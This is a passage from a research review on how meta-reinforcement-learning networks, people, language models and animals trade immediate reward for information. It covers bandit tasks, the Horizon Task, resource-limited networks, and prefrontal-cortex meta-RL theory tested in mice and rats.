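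To support this explanation, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit with different random records in its memory. Its choices varied a lot between runs at first and became more uniform with experience. They acknowledge that the explanation rests on such observations and has no theoretical proof.

A greedy agent could produce the same result. Luck would determine which arm looked best in the first few pulls, so the agent's choices would differ between runs, but later it would choose the best arm in most runs. Greedy choice can also score well in short bandits, as it did in the ten-pull bandits of Duan and colleagues. Rentschler and Roberts did not compare their agent with a greedy method that knows the true distribution of payoffs, so the version without credit may have performed well because the bandit needed little exploration.

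An experimenter could check for pseudo-Thompson sampling by keeping the evidence about the current task fixed, changing only irrelevant parts of the record, and seeing whether the agent's choices vary more when the evidence is weak.

If the explanation is correct, it affects the interpretation of any agent that gives up immediate reward. An agent could sometimes pull an arm with a lower expected reward and learn from the result, even though the later reward could not have caused this behaviour because training never gave credit for it. The exploration would be a side effect of how the network makes predictions.

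The eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues could help distinguish this side effect from deliberate information-seeking. Neither greedy choice nor Thompson sampling ever pulls arm 11, so a transformer trained with γ = 0 should ignore it, while one trained with γ = 0.9 should learn to pull it first. Rentschler and Roberts's results suggest that credit for later reward matters more in harder tasks. Rentschler and Roberts think sampling works less well in Frozen Lake because rewards further in the future are harder to predict.

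### Paying for a look

*To observe or to bet?* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2024) tested children, adults and meta-RL networks on a game that almost completely separates reward from information. On each of 12 turns, exactly one of two doors has a prize. The player can either bet on a door, which may win a coin but shows nothing until the end of the game, or observe where the prize is, which wins nothing. The same door has the prize with probability ρ on every turn, where ρ is between 0.5 and 1.

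Looking therefore means giving up a bet, which is worth 0.5 coins to a player who knows nothing. The value of a single look depends on ρ. If ρ is 1, a look guarantees that the player wins the remaining 11 bets, which adds 5.5 coins. If ρ is 0.75, it adds about 1.4 coins, and if ρ is 0.5, it adds nothing. A player who knows ρ but not which door is better should look once in the first two cases and never in the last.

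Yiu and colleagues trained five networks on games with ρ drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. At every value of ρ, all five looked exactly once, on the first turn, and then always bet on the door where they had seen the prize.

This is a second clear case of networks giving up reward for information, since the player can learn only by looking, and looking wins no coins. The networks did not adjust to the value of the information, but they could not know ρ before they looked. Across all the games they trained on, one look followed by 11 bets earns an average of 7.3 coins, compared with 6 from betting blindly, so looking once was sensible.

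Two changes to the game would test whether the networks adjust how often they look. The experimenters could tell a network the value of ρ, in which case an ideal network would look only when ρ was above about 0.65. They could also change the number of turns. A rough calculation suggests that, with ρ unknown, looking again after the first turn is worthwhile only in games of more than 28 turns. Yiu and colleagues used 12 turns because children have short attention spans, and they plan to design versions in which the best number of looks depends on ρ.

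### The missing measurement

No published experiment seems to have directly measured how the amount of immediate reward a trained meta-RL agent will give up for information changes with its horizon or with the value of the information. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* notes more broadly that evidence is still limited on which exploration strategies emerge in meta-trained recurrent networks.

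Lange and Sprekeler come closest to measuring the most reward a network would give up for information. Their count of exploratory pulls shows how much reward networks gave up before they abandoned a bad arm, and how this varied with lifetime, spread and noise. But the first pull always gave up 1, so the count shows only how much information the networks gathered with that amount fixed. It also mixes networks trained separately on different horizons.

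*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) points out that each extra step a language-model agent takes to gather information adds computing charges, delay and effort for the user. Its method gives the agent information about its uncertainty and these burdens so that it can decide whether to continue. If an agent weighed the burdens well under this method, that would show it could use this information when given it, but not that meta-RL had taught it to work out what information is worth.

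An experimenter could use the bandit with the informative arm to measure directly how much immediate reward a network gives up for information at each horizon. They would train one network on lifetimes of one to five pulls and subtract an amount from arm 11's payoff that varies between lifetimes. The network would see both this amount and the number of pulls left. The experimenter would then freeze the network and find the largest expected loss at which it still pulls arm 11 first. For an ideal agent, that limit rises with the number of pulls left. For a network that had learned only to start with arm 11, the limit would be the same at every horizon.

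## Directed and random exploration in people and in trained networks

Psychologists usually use the Horizon Task to measure how people's exploration changes with the number of choices they have left. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) introduced the task in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*. It measures directed and random exploration separately. In directed exploration, people choose an option because they know little about it. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, so they sometimes pick an option that looks worse.

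### The Horizon Task

Directed and random exploration are hard to tell apart in an ordinary bandit. People mostly pull the arms that have paid well, so the arms they know least about are usually the ones that have paid worst. Someone who goes back to such an arm may want to learn more about it, or may have chosen carelessly. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this overlap between reward and information may be why earlier experiments disagreed about whether people seek information at all.

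They solved this by controlling the first few pulls of each game. A game has two slot machines. One pays an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. Each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8. For the first four pulls, the computer tells the player which machine to use. The player uses each machine twice in "equal" games, and one machine once and the other three times in "unequal" games. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and can see from the start how long the game will be.

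The analysis uses only the first free choice. By then, what the player knows about each machine does not depend on which one they prefer, and short and long games differ only in how many choices remain. Wilson and colleagues model that choice as follows:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(ΔR + αΔI + B) / σ ))

ΔR is the average payoff the player has seen from machine A minus the average from machine B. ΔI is 1 if machine A is the lesser-known machine, −1 if machine B is, and 0 in equal games. The term B is any preference the player has for one side of the screen. The information bonus, α, is the number of points by which the lesser-known machine must trail for the player to have no preference between the two. The decision noise, σ, measures how loosely the player's choices follow these quantities.

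The table shows how often a player would choose the lesser-known machine with some made-up values of α and σ, ignoring any side preference.

| Lesser-known machine's average | Noise 5, no bonus | Noise 10, no bonus | Noise 5, bonus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points lower | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 8 points higher | 83% | 69% | 96% |

Extra noise and an information bonus both make the player choose the lesser-known machine more often when it has paid less than the other. When it has paid more, a bonus still makes the player choose it more often, but noise makes the player choose it less often. Equal games, in which neither machine offers more information than the other, provide a separate measure of noise.

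### What the players did

Thirty-one Princeton students each played 320 games, half of them short and half long. In long games, players chose the lesser-known machine half the time when its average was 8 points lower, so they were giving up roughly 8 points for information. They would recover those points if the information improved each of the five remaining choices by 1.6 points on average. This information bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 players compared, and decision noise was larger for 28.

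Short games serve as a control because information has no use in them. A player who likes unfamiliar machines for their own sake would show a bonus in short games too, and a player who explores at random would show no bonus in either. A bonus that increases with the horizon is therefore evidence against both explanations. It does not show that players calculate the value of the information, since they could follow a simple rule such as trying the lesser-known machine whenever the game is long.

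Wilson and colleagues fitted the same model to the simulated choices of an ideal player. The ideal player's bonus also increased with the horizon, but the students' bonus was larger, so they gave up too much reward for information.

The increase in noise is harder to interpret, because an ideal player has no decision noise. In an equal game, another look at either machine is worth about the same, so choosing the one with the lower average gives up reward without gaining extra information. But the ideal bonus is hard to calculate, and choosing more variably is an easier way to explore. Wilson and colleagues suggest that random exploration may also make up for a badly set bonus. On this view, the noise is a purposeful strategy because people increase it when exploring is more useful, even though they don't make any single noisy choice to learn something in particular.

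Players may also make more mistakes in long games. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, point out that the right choice is much harder to compute when more choices follow. An experimenter could test this by showing the payoffs of both machines after every free choice. Players would then learn the same amount whatever they chose, so exploring would have no value even in a long game. If their noise still increased with the horizon, the increase would not be a way of exploring.

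### Replications and differences between people

Both effects have replicated. Wang and Wilson found them in 65 students. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, found them in 169,376 games played by 1,392 people aged 10 to 74, using data pooled from several earlier studies, including the original one.

The increase in the information bonus is smaller in the later data. To compare experiments of different sizes, we can divide the average increase by how much it varies from person to person. This ratio, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.92 in the original experiment, 0.66 in Wang and Wilson's and 0.42 in the pooled data. Some of the difference may come from which participants were included, since Luo and colleagues kept everyone, while Wang and Wilson excluded 15 of their 80 participants for not reliably finding the better machine.

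Directed and random exploration seem to depend on partly different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of this region, at the front of the brain, affected directed but not random exploration. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* reports that atomoxetine, which acts on the brain's norepinephrine system, reduced the increase in choice noise from short to long games.

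*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compares people's exploration with how steeply they discount later rewards. The link with directed exploration makes sense if people seek information for its later use. The lack of a link with random exploration does not support the idea that people add noise to their choices to gain later reward, though it does not rule it out.

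Differences in how people explore are harder to connect to anything outside the laboratory. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found less directed exploration in people with depression and more random exploration in people with ADHD or schizophrenia. However, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that measures of exploration carry over from one bandit task to another and are not linked to personality or psychiatric assessments.

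### How random is random exploration?

Decision noise is whatever the model can't explain, so it may include choices that follow a rule the model leaves out. Wang and Wilson tested this by secretly giving players the same game twice, several minutes apart, with the same forced pulls and payoffs.

If the noise were completely random, the two choices would be independent, so a player who picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time would choose differently on the two occasions 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If the choices followed a fixed rule based on what the player saw, they would never differ. The players' inconsistency fell between these two predictions and was greater in long games.

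Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability came from a consistent response to the game (range about 5% to 29%). In simulations, their method estimated random noise accurately but underestimated the standard deviation of the consistent part by about 32%. Roughly correcting for this would raise the estimate to about a quarter. The rest may not be truly random, because it includes anything else that differed between the two occasions, such as where players were looking or what they remembered from earlier games.

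Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict people's first free choices. These networks imitate people and are not meta-RL agents. If the extra variability in long games followed a complicated rule, flexible networks should learn part of that rule and narrow the gap in prediction accuracy between short and long games. The table gives the percentage of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly, averaged over several network designs.

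| Data and model | Logistic model: short games | Logistic model: long games | Networks: short games | Networks: long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players pooled | 80.7 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Players distinguished | 79.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 |
| First game only | 88.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 75.3 |

The gap between short and long games narrowed noticeably only for first games, and that was because the networks predicted short games worse than the simple model did, not because they predicted long games better. When the models could distinguish between players, the networks improved about equally on short and long games. So the networks found little structure specific to long games.

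This supports the view that random exploration is substantially random, but lower predictability does not always mean more noise. In the made-up example above, always guessing the likelier choice would be right 83% of the time for a player with a noise of 5 and no bonus. For a player with the same noise and a bonus of 8, the guesses would be right 50% of the time when the lesser-known machine was behind and 96% when it was ahead, or 73% on average. Some of the gap may therefore come from directed exploration. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure attention, boredom or small movements, any of which might have influenced the choices.

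Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, which we would expect if people explore less when information is less useful. The last choice was still harder to predict than the only choice in a short game. However, the network that predicted these choices used its own earlier predictions as input instead of the player's actual choices.

### A weaker response to reward

Wang and Wilson found that the consistent and random parts of the noise increased by about the same factor from short to long games. They suggest that this is because reward has a weaker influence on choice in long games. If a player gives the difference in payoffs only a fraction β of its usual weight, the choice depends on the sign of

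βΔR + AΔI + b + noise

where A is the player's underlying preference for information and b is the side preference. Dividing everything by β does not change the sign, so the player behaves exactly as if reward had its full weight and every other term were 1/β times as large.

*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reaches a similar conclusion using response times as well as choices. In its model, a person decides when accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. Choices could become more variable because the threshold is lower, so that people decide on less evidence, or because the reward signal is weaker relative to the noise. The weaker signal accounted for most of the change with horizon. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* instead attributes the lower random exploration of older adults to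 the threshold.

A weaker response to reward would also increase the measured information bonus, because the bonus is one of the terms divided by β. Suppose a player mildly likes unfamiliar machines equally in every game, but pays less attention to points in long games. The measured bonus would increase with the horizon even though the player's interest in information had not changed. The player would give up more points for information in long games, but not because the information had become more useful.

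Researchers can check whether only the weight on reward changed by comparing the increases in the bonus and the noise. If so, both would increase by the same factor, and a player who had no bonus in short games would have none in long games. A larger increase in the bonus would be better evidence that people seek information because they can use it.

### Networks with a limit on their complexity

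Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, gave trained networks similar tests. They propose that people explore as well as they can with limited mental resources. To model this, they trained RL² networks to maximise reward while limiting how complicated the learned strategy could be. The training problem is

maximise E [ Σ r_t ], subject to KL( q(W) ‖ p(W) ) ≤ C

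where W stands for the network's weights. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight, but here it finds a probability distribution q over possible values. The distribution p is a fixed starting point, and the KL term measures how far q has moved from it. This distance is the amount of information needed to describe the network to someone who already knows p, so Binz and Schulz call it the description length. They measure it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If C is very small, the weights have to stay close to the starting distribution and the network can learn only a crude strategy. If C is large enough, the limit has no effect and the method is the same as RL².

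They first compared these networks with 44 people who had each played 20 two-armed bandits of ten pulls. To describe how a player explores, they used a formula from earlier work by Samuel Gershman:

P(choose arm 1) = Φ( w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU )

V is the difference between the two arms' estimated payoffs, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and TU is the total uncertainty about both. Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large w₂ means the player favours the more uncertain arm, which is directed exploration. A large w₁ means the player's choices are equally variable however much they know. A large w₃ means choices are more variable when the player is more uncertain, as in Thompson sampling.

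Binz and Schulz then trained networks with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats.

| Limit in nats | How the networks explored |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Noisy choices based on estimated payoffs |
| 100 to 1,000 | Increasingly like Thompson sampling, with some influence of estimated payoffs alone |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Mostly like Thompson sampling, with a little directed exploration |

Directed exploration appeared only in the more complex networks, and it was a minor part of their strategy. But the formula describes only a network's choices, so a network with a large w₃ may be making them without sampling from its beliefs, as in the pseudo-Thompson sampling that Rentschler and Roberts propose.

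The networks fitted people's choices better than Gershman's formula did, scoring 5,563 against 6,159 on a measure where lower is better. They also best described the choices of 32 of the 44 people. This suggests that people's strategies resemble those that reward training produces in networks with limited complexity, but not that people acquired them in the same way.

Binz and Schulz next used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players make 100 choices among four arms. Two arms give 100 points per pull but also carry occasional penalties that average 125 per pull, for a net loss of 25. The other two give 50 points with penalties that average 25, for a net gain of 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair, but people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, keep choosing the first. Networks with a low enough limit also kept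 choosing the first pair.

Binz and Schulz explain that the constant gain is easier to learn than the irregular penalty, so a network with little capacity learns only the gain. It chooses the worse arms because it overestimates them, not to gather information. The Horizon Task avoids much of this problem because players have seen payoffs from both machines and the experimenter knows exactly what they saw.

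### Giving the networks the Horizon Task

Binz and Schulz also trained networks on the Horizon Task and compared them with the results of Somerville and colleagues (2017), who tested 147 people aged 12 to 28. They counted a first free choice as directed exploration if the player picked the lesser-known machine in an unequal game, and as random exploration if the player picked the machine with the lower average in an equal game. People did both more often in long games. The increase in directed exploration was larger in older participants, while the increase in random exploration did not depend on age.

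The networks showed the same pattern, with description length in place of age. They used both kinds of exploration more in long games, but game length accounted for about 20% of the variation in directed exploration and only 3% in random exploration. Raising the limit on description length strengthened the effect of game length on directed exploration and left its effect on random exploration unchanged.

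Training rewarded these networks only for points, so the increase in directed exploration must come from the points that information later earned. We can't conclude the same for people because we don't know what shaped their preferences. Binz and Schulz trained the networks on the same mix of games as in the human experiment. If each network played both short and long games, it must also have used the number of choices left, because the forced pulls are the same in both. Lange and Sprekeler's experiment could not show this, since each of their networks trained on a single lifetime length.

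The results do not show the maximum reward a network would give up for information. Two networks could choose the lesser-known machine equally often, one because it accepts a loss of 8 points for information and the other because it chooses almost at random. Fitting the model of Wilson and colleagues to the networks' choices would separate the information bonus from the noise. Noise would also be easier to measure in networks than in people, because a network outputs the probability of each choice and the experimenter can replay exactly the same game.

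The networks did not fully match people. Description length affected the networks' directed exploration about half as much as age affected people's. Binz and Schulz thought people might expect noisier payoffs than the task gives, so they retrained the networks with 50% more noise, which reduced the difference but did not remove it. People also explored at random more than the networks did in both kinds of game. Binz and Schulz suggest adding occasional random choices to the model, which would treat people's extra randomness as error rather than strategy.

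### Language models

Most tests of exploration in language models use prompting alone, so any exploration they find comes from the models' general training, not from meta-RL on bandits. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, found that GPT-3 tended to avoid uncertain slot machines, though slightly less so after playing several games. Zhang and colleagues gave newer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two bandit tasks that people had also played. When the models reasoned before choosing, they showed directed and random exploration similar to people's in a simple two-armed bandit, but explored less effectively than people in a four-armed one whose payoffs kept changing. Neither task varied the horizon, so these results can't show whether the models explore more when information is more useful. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025)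 uses the Horizon Task to evaluate Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices. Any directed exploration in Centaur could be copied from people, just as the models that Chen and colleagues trained to match UCB copied that algorithm's exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) argues that bandits are too narrow a test, and uses a game in which players combine known elements to discover new ones. No published study seems to have given the Horizon Task to a language model trained by meta-RL, although the task needs only a text prompt and a count of the choices left.

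## Learning-to-learn models of the prefrontal cortex

People and trained networks both explore more when they have more choices left, but this does not show that brains learn to explore the way networks do. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) propose that the prefrontal cortex is a meta-RL system. If they are right, animals could learn to give up reward for information just as the network in their 2016 paper learned to pull arm 11 of the eleven-armed bandit. But the experiments behind the theory mostly test whether animals and networks use information, not whether they give up reward to get it.

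### A slow teacher and a fast learner

Some neurons release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In the standard account, this signal, called the reward prediction error, changes the connections between neurons in the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. Actions that led to better-than-expected rewards then become more likely.

Two findings fit this account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, as if they were running their own learning method. And dopamine responses reflect knowledge of how a task works, which simple learning from rewarded actions would not provide.

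The theory rests on three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it form a recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards. Second, dopamine adjusts the connections in this network through ordinary reinforcement learning. Third, animals face a series of related tasks. These conditions produce a fast learner in RL². Dopamine would drive the slow outer loop, and prefrontal activity would carry out the fast inner loop.

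The prediction error in the model is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the network's own estimate of the reward still to come. This formula shows how dopamine could teach an animal to give up reward for information. Suppose a brain that worked this way played the eleven-armed bandit with a discount factor of 0.8, and at first expected what a blind search would earn, which is 6.81 after discounting. Arm 11 pays only 0.55 on average. If the network can already read the clue, its estimate for the other four pulls rises to 14.76, and the error is 0.55 + 0.8 × 14.76 − 6.81, or about +5.6. Dopamine would strengthen the choice of arm 11 despite the low payoff. If the network can't yet read the clue, the error is about −1.8, and dopamine would weaken that choice.

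Dopamine seems to respond to inferred values. In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at a target on the left or the right. Only one target gave juice, and which one did sometimes switched. After a monkey saw one target's reward change, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had experienced that target's new value. The prediction errors in Wang and colleagues' network followed the same pattern.

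The fast learning process can also differ from the slow one that trained it. The 2016 network learned faster when payoffs changed more often, and the 2018 simulations reproduced an experiment in which people did the same. The 2018 network's fitted learning rates were thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were.

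The arms in this bandit were again linked, so both were equally informative. The researchers also trained the network with a discount factor of 0.1, so rewards more than one pull ahead barely counted. Giving up reward for information therefore had almost no benefit during training. The network still learned to learn, because using past results raises the next reward. A network can thus learn to use information without learning to give up reward to get it.

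### Harlow's monkeys

The phrase "learning to learn" comes from the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment. He showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty well, and let it choose one. He then shuffled the objects' positions and let the monkey choose again, with the food always under the same object. After six trials, he brought in two new objects. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After practice with many pairs, they guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even if the first guess was wrong.

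In 2016, Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The network received only pixels as input and selected things by turning its view towards them. It got a reward of 0.2 for looking at a cross in the centre, and then two photographs appeared. Selecting one gave a reward of +1 and selecting the other gave −1. The same pair appeared for up to ten trials, with the sides shuffled. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on photographs it had never seen.

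Successful networks, like the monkeys, guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second onward. But even with the best settings, only 43% of random seeds reached the highest possible performance with two stacked recurrent layers, and 26% did with a single layer. In 2018, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six trials per pair, and 14 of 50 networks reached the maximum. These 14 first spent a median of about 3,400 lifetimes just learning to look at the cross and select pictures.

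The first choice has an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 whichever photograph the network selects. Either choice also reveals the roles of both photographs, so the network gives up no reward to learn them. Excluding the rewards for looking at the cross, the best possible average total over ten trials is 9, because only the first trial is a guess.

In the task with the sign behind a barrier, random guesses lost reward on average, which could explain why agents in the failed runs stopped collecting objects. In the Harlow task, guessing loses no reward on average, and most networks still failed. Learning to use information can be difficult even when getting it sacrifices no reward, although part of the difficulty in the Harlow task was visual.

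The researchers also checked that the 2018 networks had learned the roles of the pictures and not a simpler strategy. They trained networks on a version that kept the same rewarded picture throughout a lifetime but replaced the unrewarded one on every trial, and performance was the same. However, an agent could solve this version from the second trial without using the reward, by always picking the picture it had seen before. A variant that Wang and colleagues describe in the 2016 paper is a better check, because the returning picture may be either the one to select or the one to avoid.

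A small change to Harlow's task would require an agent to give up immediate reward for information. Suppose a third picture always gave a reward of 0.5. Over six trials, an agent that kept choosing it would earn 3. An agent that first tried an unknown picture would earn an average of 0 on the first trial and 5 over the rest. An ideal agent should therefore give up 0.5 on the first trial. With only one trial, it should choose the third picture.

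### The two-step task

The two-step task comes from research on how people and animals plan. In the first stage of each trial, the player chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own second-stage state but occasionally leads to the other action's state. The second-stage state then gives a reward with some probability.

In the 2016 version, the first action led to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25, and the second action did the reverse. One of these states gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changed at random between lifetimes of ten trials. The first-stage actions had expected rewards of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 0.3. The paper gives their values as 0.9 and 0.1, but those are the values of the second-stage states. In the 2018 version, the more likely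 transition had a probability of 0.8, lifetimes lasted 100 trials, and the two states had a 2.5% chance of swapping reward probabilities at the start of each trial.

Researchers use this task to distinguish model-free learning, which credits a reward to the action that came before it, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead. The two should produce different stay probabilities, where the stay probability is how often the player repeats its first-stage action on the next trial.

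| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

A reward after a rare transition separates the two most clearly. The other action usually leads to the rewarded state, so a player that understands the transitions should switch to it.

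The trained networks showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained their weights. Wang and colleagues (2018) also found that the network's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based planner (r² = 0.89), and that errors from a model-free learner explained almost no additional variance. The researchers suggest that model-based behaviour in the brain might likewise arise from model-free dopamine training.

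### Planning or a good habit?

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that never look ahead and still produce the model-based pattern of stay probabilities, so this pattern does not prove that a network plans. One agent learns a separate response to each combination of outcome and second-stage state on the last trial, such as choosing action A after a reward in state *a*. Another estimates which second-stage state is currently the good one and has a fixed habit of choosing the action that usually leads there.

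The simplest form of the analysis can go wrong even without such agents. In a simplified task with larger differences in reward, an ordinary model-free learner also appeared partly model-based. It tended to prefer its chosen action more strongly before trials that ended in a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, and the analysis counted this earlier preference as an effect of the trial. Adding a term for whether the choice was correct fixed this problem, but did not distinguish the other two agents from model-based ones.

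Wang and colleagues accept the objection and suspect that their network works without planning. In their 2018 paper, they examined the influence of the previous five trials and reported that the result rules out one model-free explanation. An agent that reacts only to the last trial would not fully explain an influence of earlier ones. But an agent that estimates which state is currently good carries that estimate from trial to trial, and Akam and colleagues found that its behaviour is very similar to a planner's.

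This agent's solution is also sensible, because the transitions are the same in every lifetime and the weights can store them. An ideal agent only needs to infer the probability that each state is the good one. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so no fixed habit of this kind works for long.

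Whichever method the networks use, they have no reason to sacrifice reward for information in their version of the task. The good and bad states have mirrored reward probabilities, so a reward in one state is exactly as informative as no reward in the other. At the start of a lifetime, each state has a 50% chance of being the good one. After one trial, the network should be 90% sure which state is good, whichever one it reached. In the 2016 version, choosing the other action at that point would reduce expected reward by 0.32 and give the network no more information than choosing the better one.

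The original version of the task, designed for people, instead has two options in each second-stage state, and the reward probabilities of all four options drift independently between 0.25 and 0.75. Trying a neglected option therefore gives information that no other choice would. But learning adds little reward. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner with the best settings earned a reward on 55.7% of trials, a model-free learner on 55.8%, and an agent that chose at random in both stages on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise reports that planning does not improve performance on this version. In 2016, Wang and colleagues used a modified task to make planning more worthwhile, and their mirrored states also removed the reason to explore.

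### Testing the theory in mice and rats

The theory implies that changes in the connections between neurons matter for slow learning across tasks, while neural activity carries out fast learning within each task. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested both claims in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts, one of which was more likely to give water, and the better spout switched every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice learned to follow recent rewards more closely.

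The researchers used light to block a molecular process that strengthens connections between neurons. Five mice that received this treatment after every choice for 30 sessions learned the strategy more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment made no detectable difference in another five mice that were already experts, so the mice did not need this strengthening to learn from trial to trial. The researchers then silenced the region before about 13% of choices. Recent rewards largely stopped influencing those choices, and the mice fell back on a bias towards one side. Their use of recent rewards mostly recovered on the following trials.

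These experiments are the most direct support for the two loops in a living brain, but they leave much of the theory open. Blocking this kind of connection change delayed learning without preventing it, so other regions or other kinds of connection change probably contribute. Silencing the region showed that mice need its activity to use past rewards, but the value estimates might come from elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues manipulated the connections directly rather than dopamine, so they did not test whether dopamine drives the connection changes. They also trained recurrent networks on the same task. The networks' signal of the difference in value between left and right grew stronger with training, but the signal in the mice's neurons did not.

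Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, studied dopamine in 18 mice performing a two-step task. The reward probabilities of the two final ports were again linked, so a reward at one meant that the other was probably worse. Accordingly, after a reward at one port, the dopamine response was lower if the next trial led to the other port. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* similarly reports that mice's dopamine responses to ambiguous cues fitted prediction errors based on their beliefs about a hidden state.

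Yet when Blanco-Pozo and colleagues stimulated or inhibited dopamine neurons at the end of a trial, the mice's later choices did not change. This fits the claim that trained animals adapt through neural activity rather than through dopamine's immediate effect on connections. It fits less well with an optional part of the theory, Wang and colleagues' 2018 suggestion that dopamine might also inform the prefrontal cortex about recent rewards. By changing this signal in a network with frozen weights, they reproduced experiments in which manipulating rats' dopamine had changed their preference between two levers. In the two-step task, mice apparently got this information from the reward itself or the sound that announced it, which the main theory allows.

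Blanco-Pozo and colleagues offer a different account of the slow learning. In their model, the cortex learns to track the hidden state by predicting what the animal will observe next, and only the deeper regions learn values and actions from dopamine. This resembles VariBAD, which trains its encoder on prediction and its policy on reward. In either account, an animal would have to learn through reward to choose informative actions, because the part that predicts observations does not choose actions.

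The mice also ignored some information that they could have used without giving up reward. A missing reward was as informative as a reward, but the mice responded to it in much the same way after common and rare transitions. An ideal agent would respond differently in the two cases, and the networks did.

Testing two predictions from the 2018 paper would give more direct evidence about dopamine's role. Blocking brief dopamine signals during early training should stop animals from developing model-based behaviour, and after the prefrontal cortex is inactivated, dopamine responses should no longer reflect the task's structure.

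### Animals that choose the poorer option

An animal may choose an option with a lower average payoff because leaving it alone has made it temporarily better. In another monkey task that Wang and colleagues simulated, the chance of a reward from a target grew for as long as the monkey left it alone. If the targets started at 40% and 10%, the second would reach 41% after four trials without a visit, so choosing it then would give up no immediate reward. In Hattori and colleagues' task, water also stayed available at a spout until the mouse collected it. Their networks learned to alternate between the sides for this reason, but the mice did not.

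A recent preprint gives a clearer example of an animal accepting less reward now for more later. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained four rats in a maze with three foraging patches, each with two reward ports. Repeated visits within a patch lowered the chance of reward there, which recovered only when the rat went to another patch. Experienced rats briefly visited a poorer patch and then returned to the rich one, often even when the poorer patch had just given a reward. The rat may give up immediate reward on such a visit, but it makes the visit to refill the rich patch, and the preprint does not separate this motive from any interest in learning about the poorer patch.

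The recordings support one part of the theory. As the rats learned the rule, the joint activity of many neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex changed, although individual neurons did not, on average, carry more information about value. In experienced rats, this joint activity shifted sharply during travel to a new patch, before the rats found out whether it would give a reward, as if they already expected the old patch to refill. Early in learning, this shift was weak or absent. The recordings do not show that dopamine caused these changes.

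Among the six sets of experiments that Wang and colleagues simulated in 2018, the lever task comes closest to requiring the network to give up immediate reward for information. One lever always pays 1, and the other pays 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125, for an average of 2 or 0.5 per pull. The network has to pull each lever five times before it gets 20 free pulls, so it gets most of its information without choosing to. But suppose the risky lever pays exactly once in its five forced pulls, which happens in about a quarter of lifetimes if the two probabilities are equally common. Its expected payoff is then about 0.95, so another pull gives up 0.05. That pull would raise the expected reward on each later pull by about 0.1, so an ideal agent should make it.

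The published results give only the overall share of risky choices, so they don't show what the network did in this situation. A clearer test would drop the forced pulls and raise the sure payoff to 1.5. The risky lever would then be worth 1.25 on average at the start, so trying it once would lose 0.25 on average but add about 0.06 to the expected reward of each later pull. Both rats and networks should try the risky lever in long sessions and avoid it when they have only one choice.

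## Belief tracking, planning and learned heuristics inside the agents

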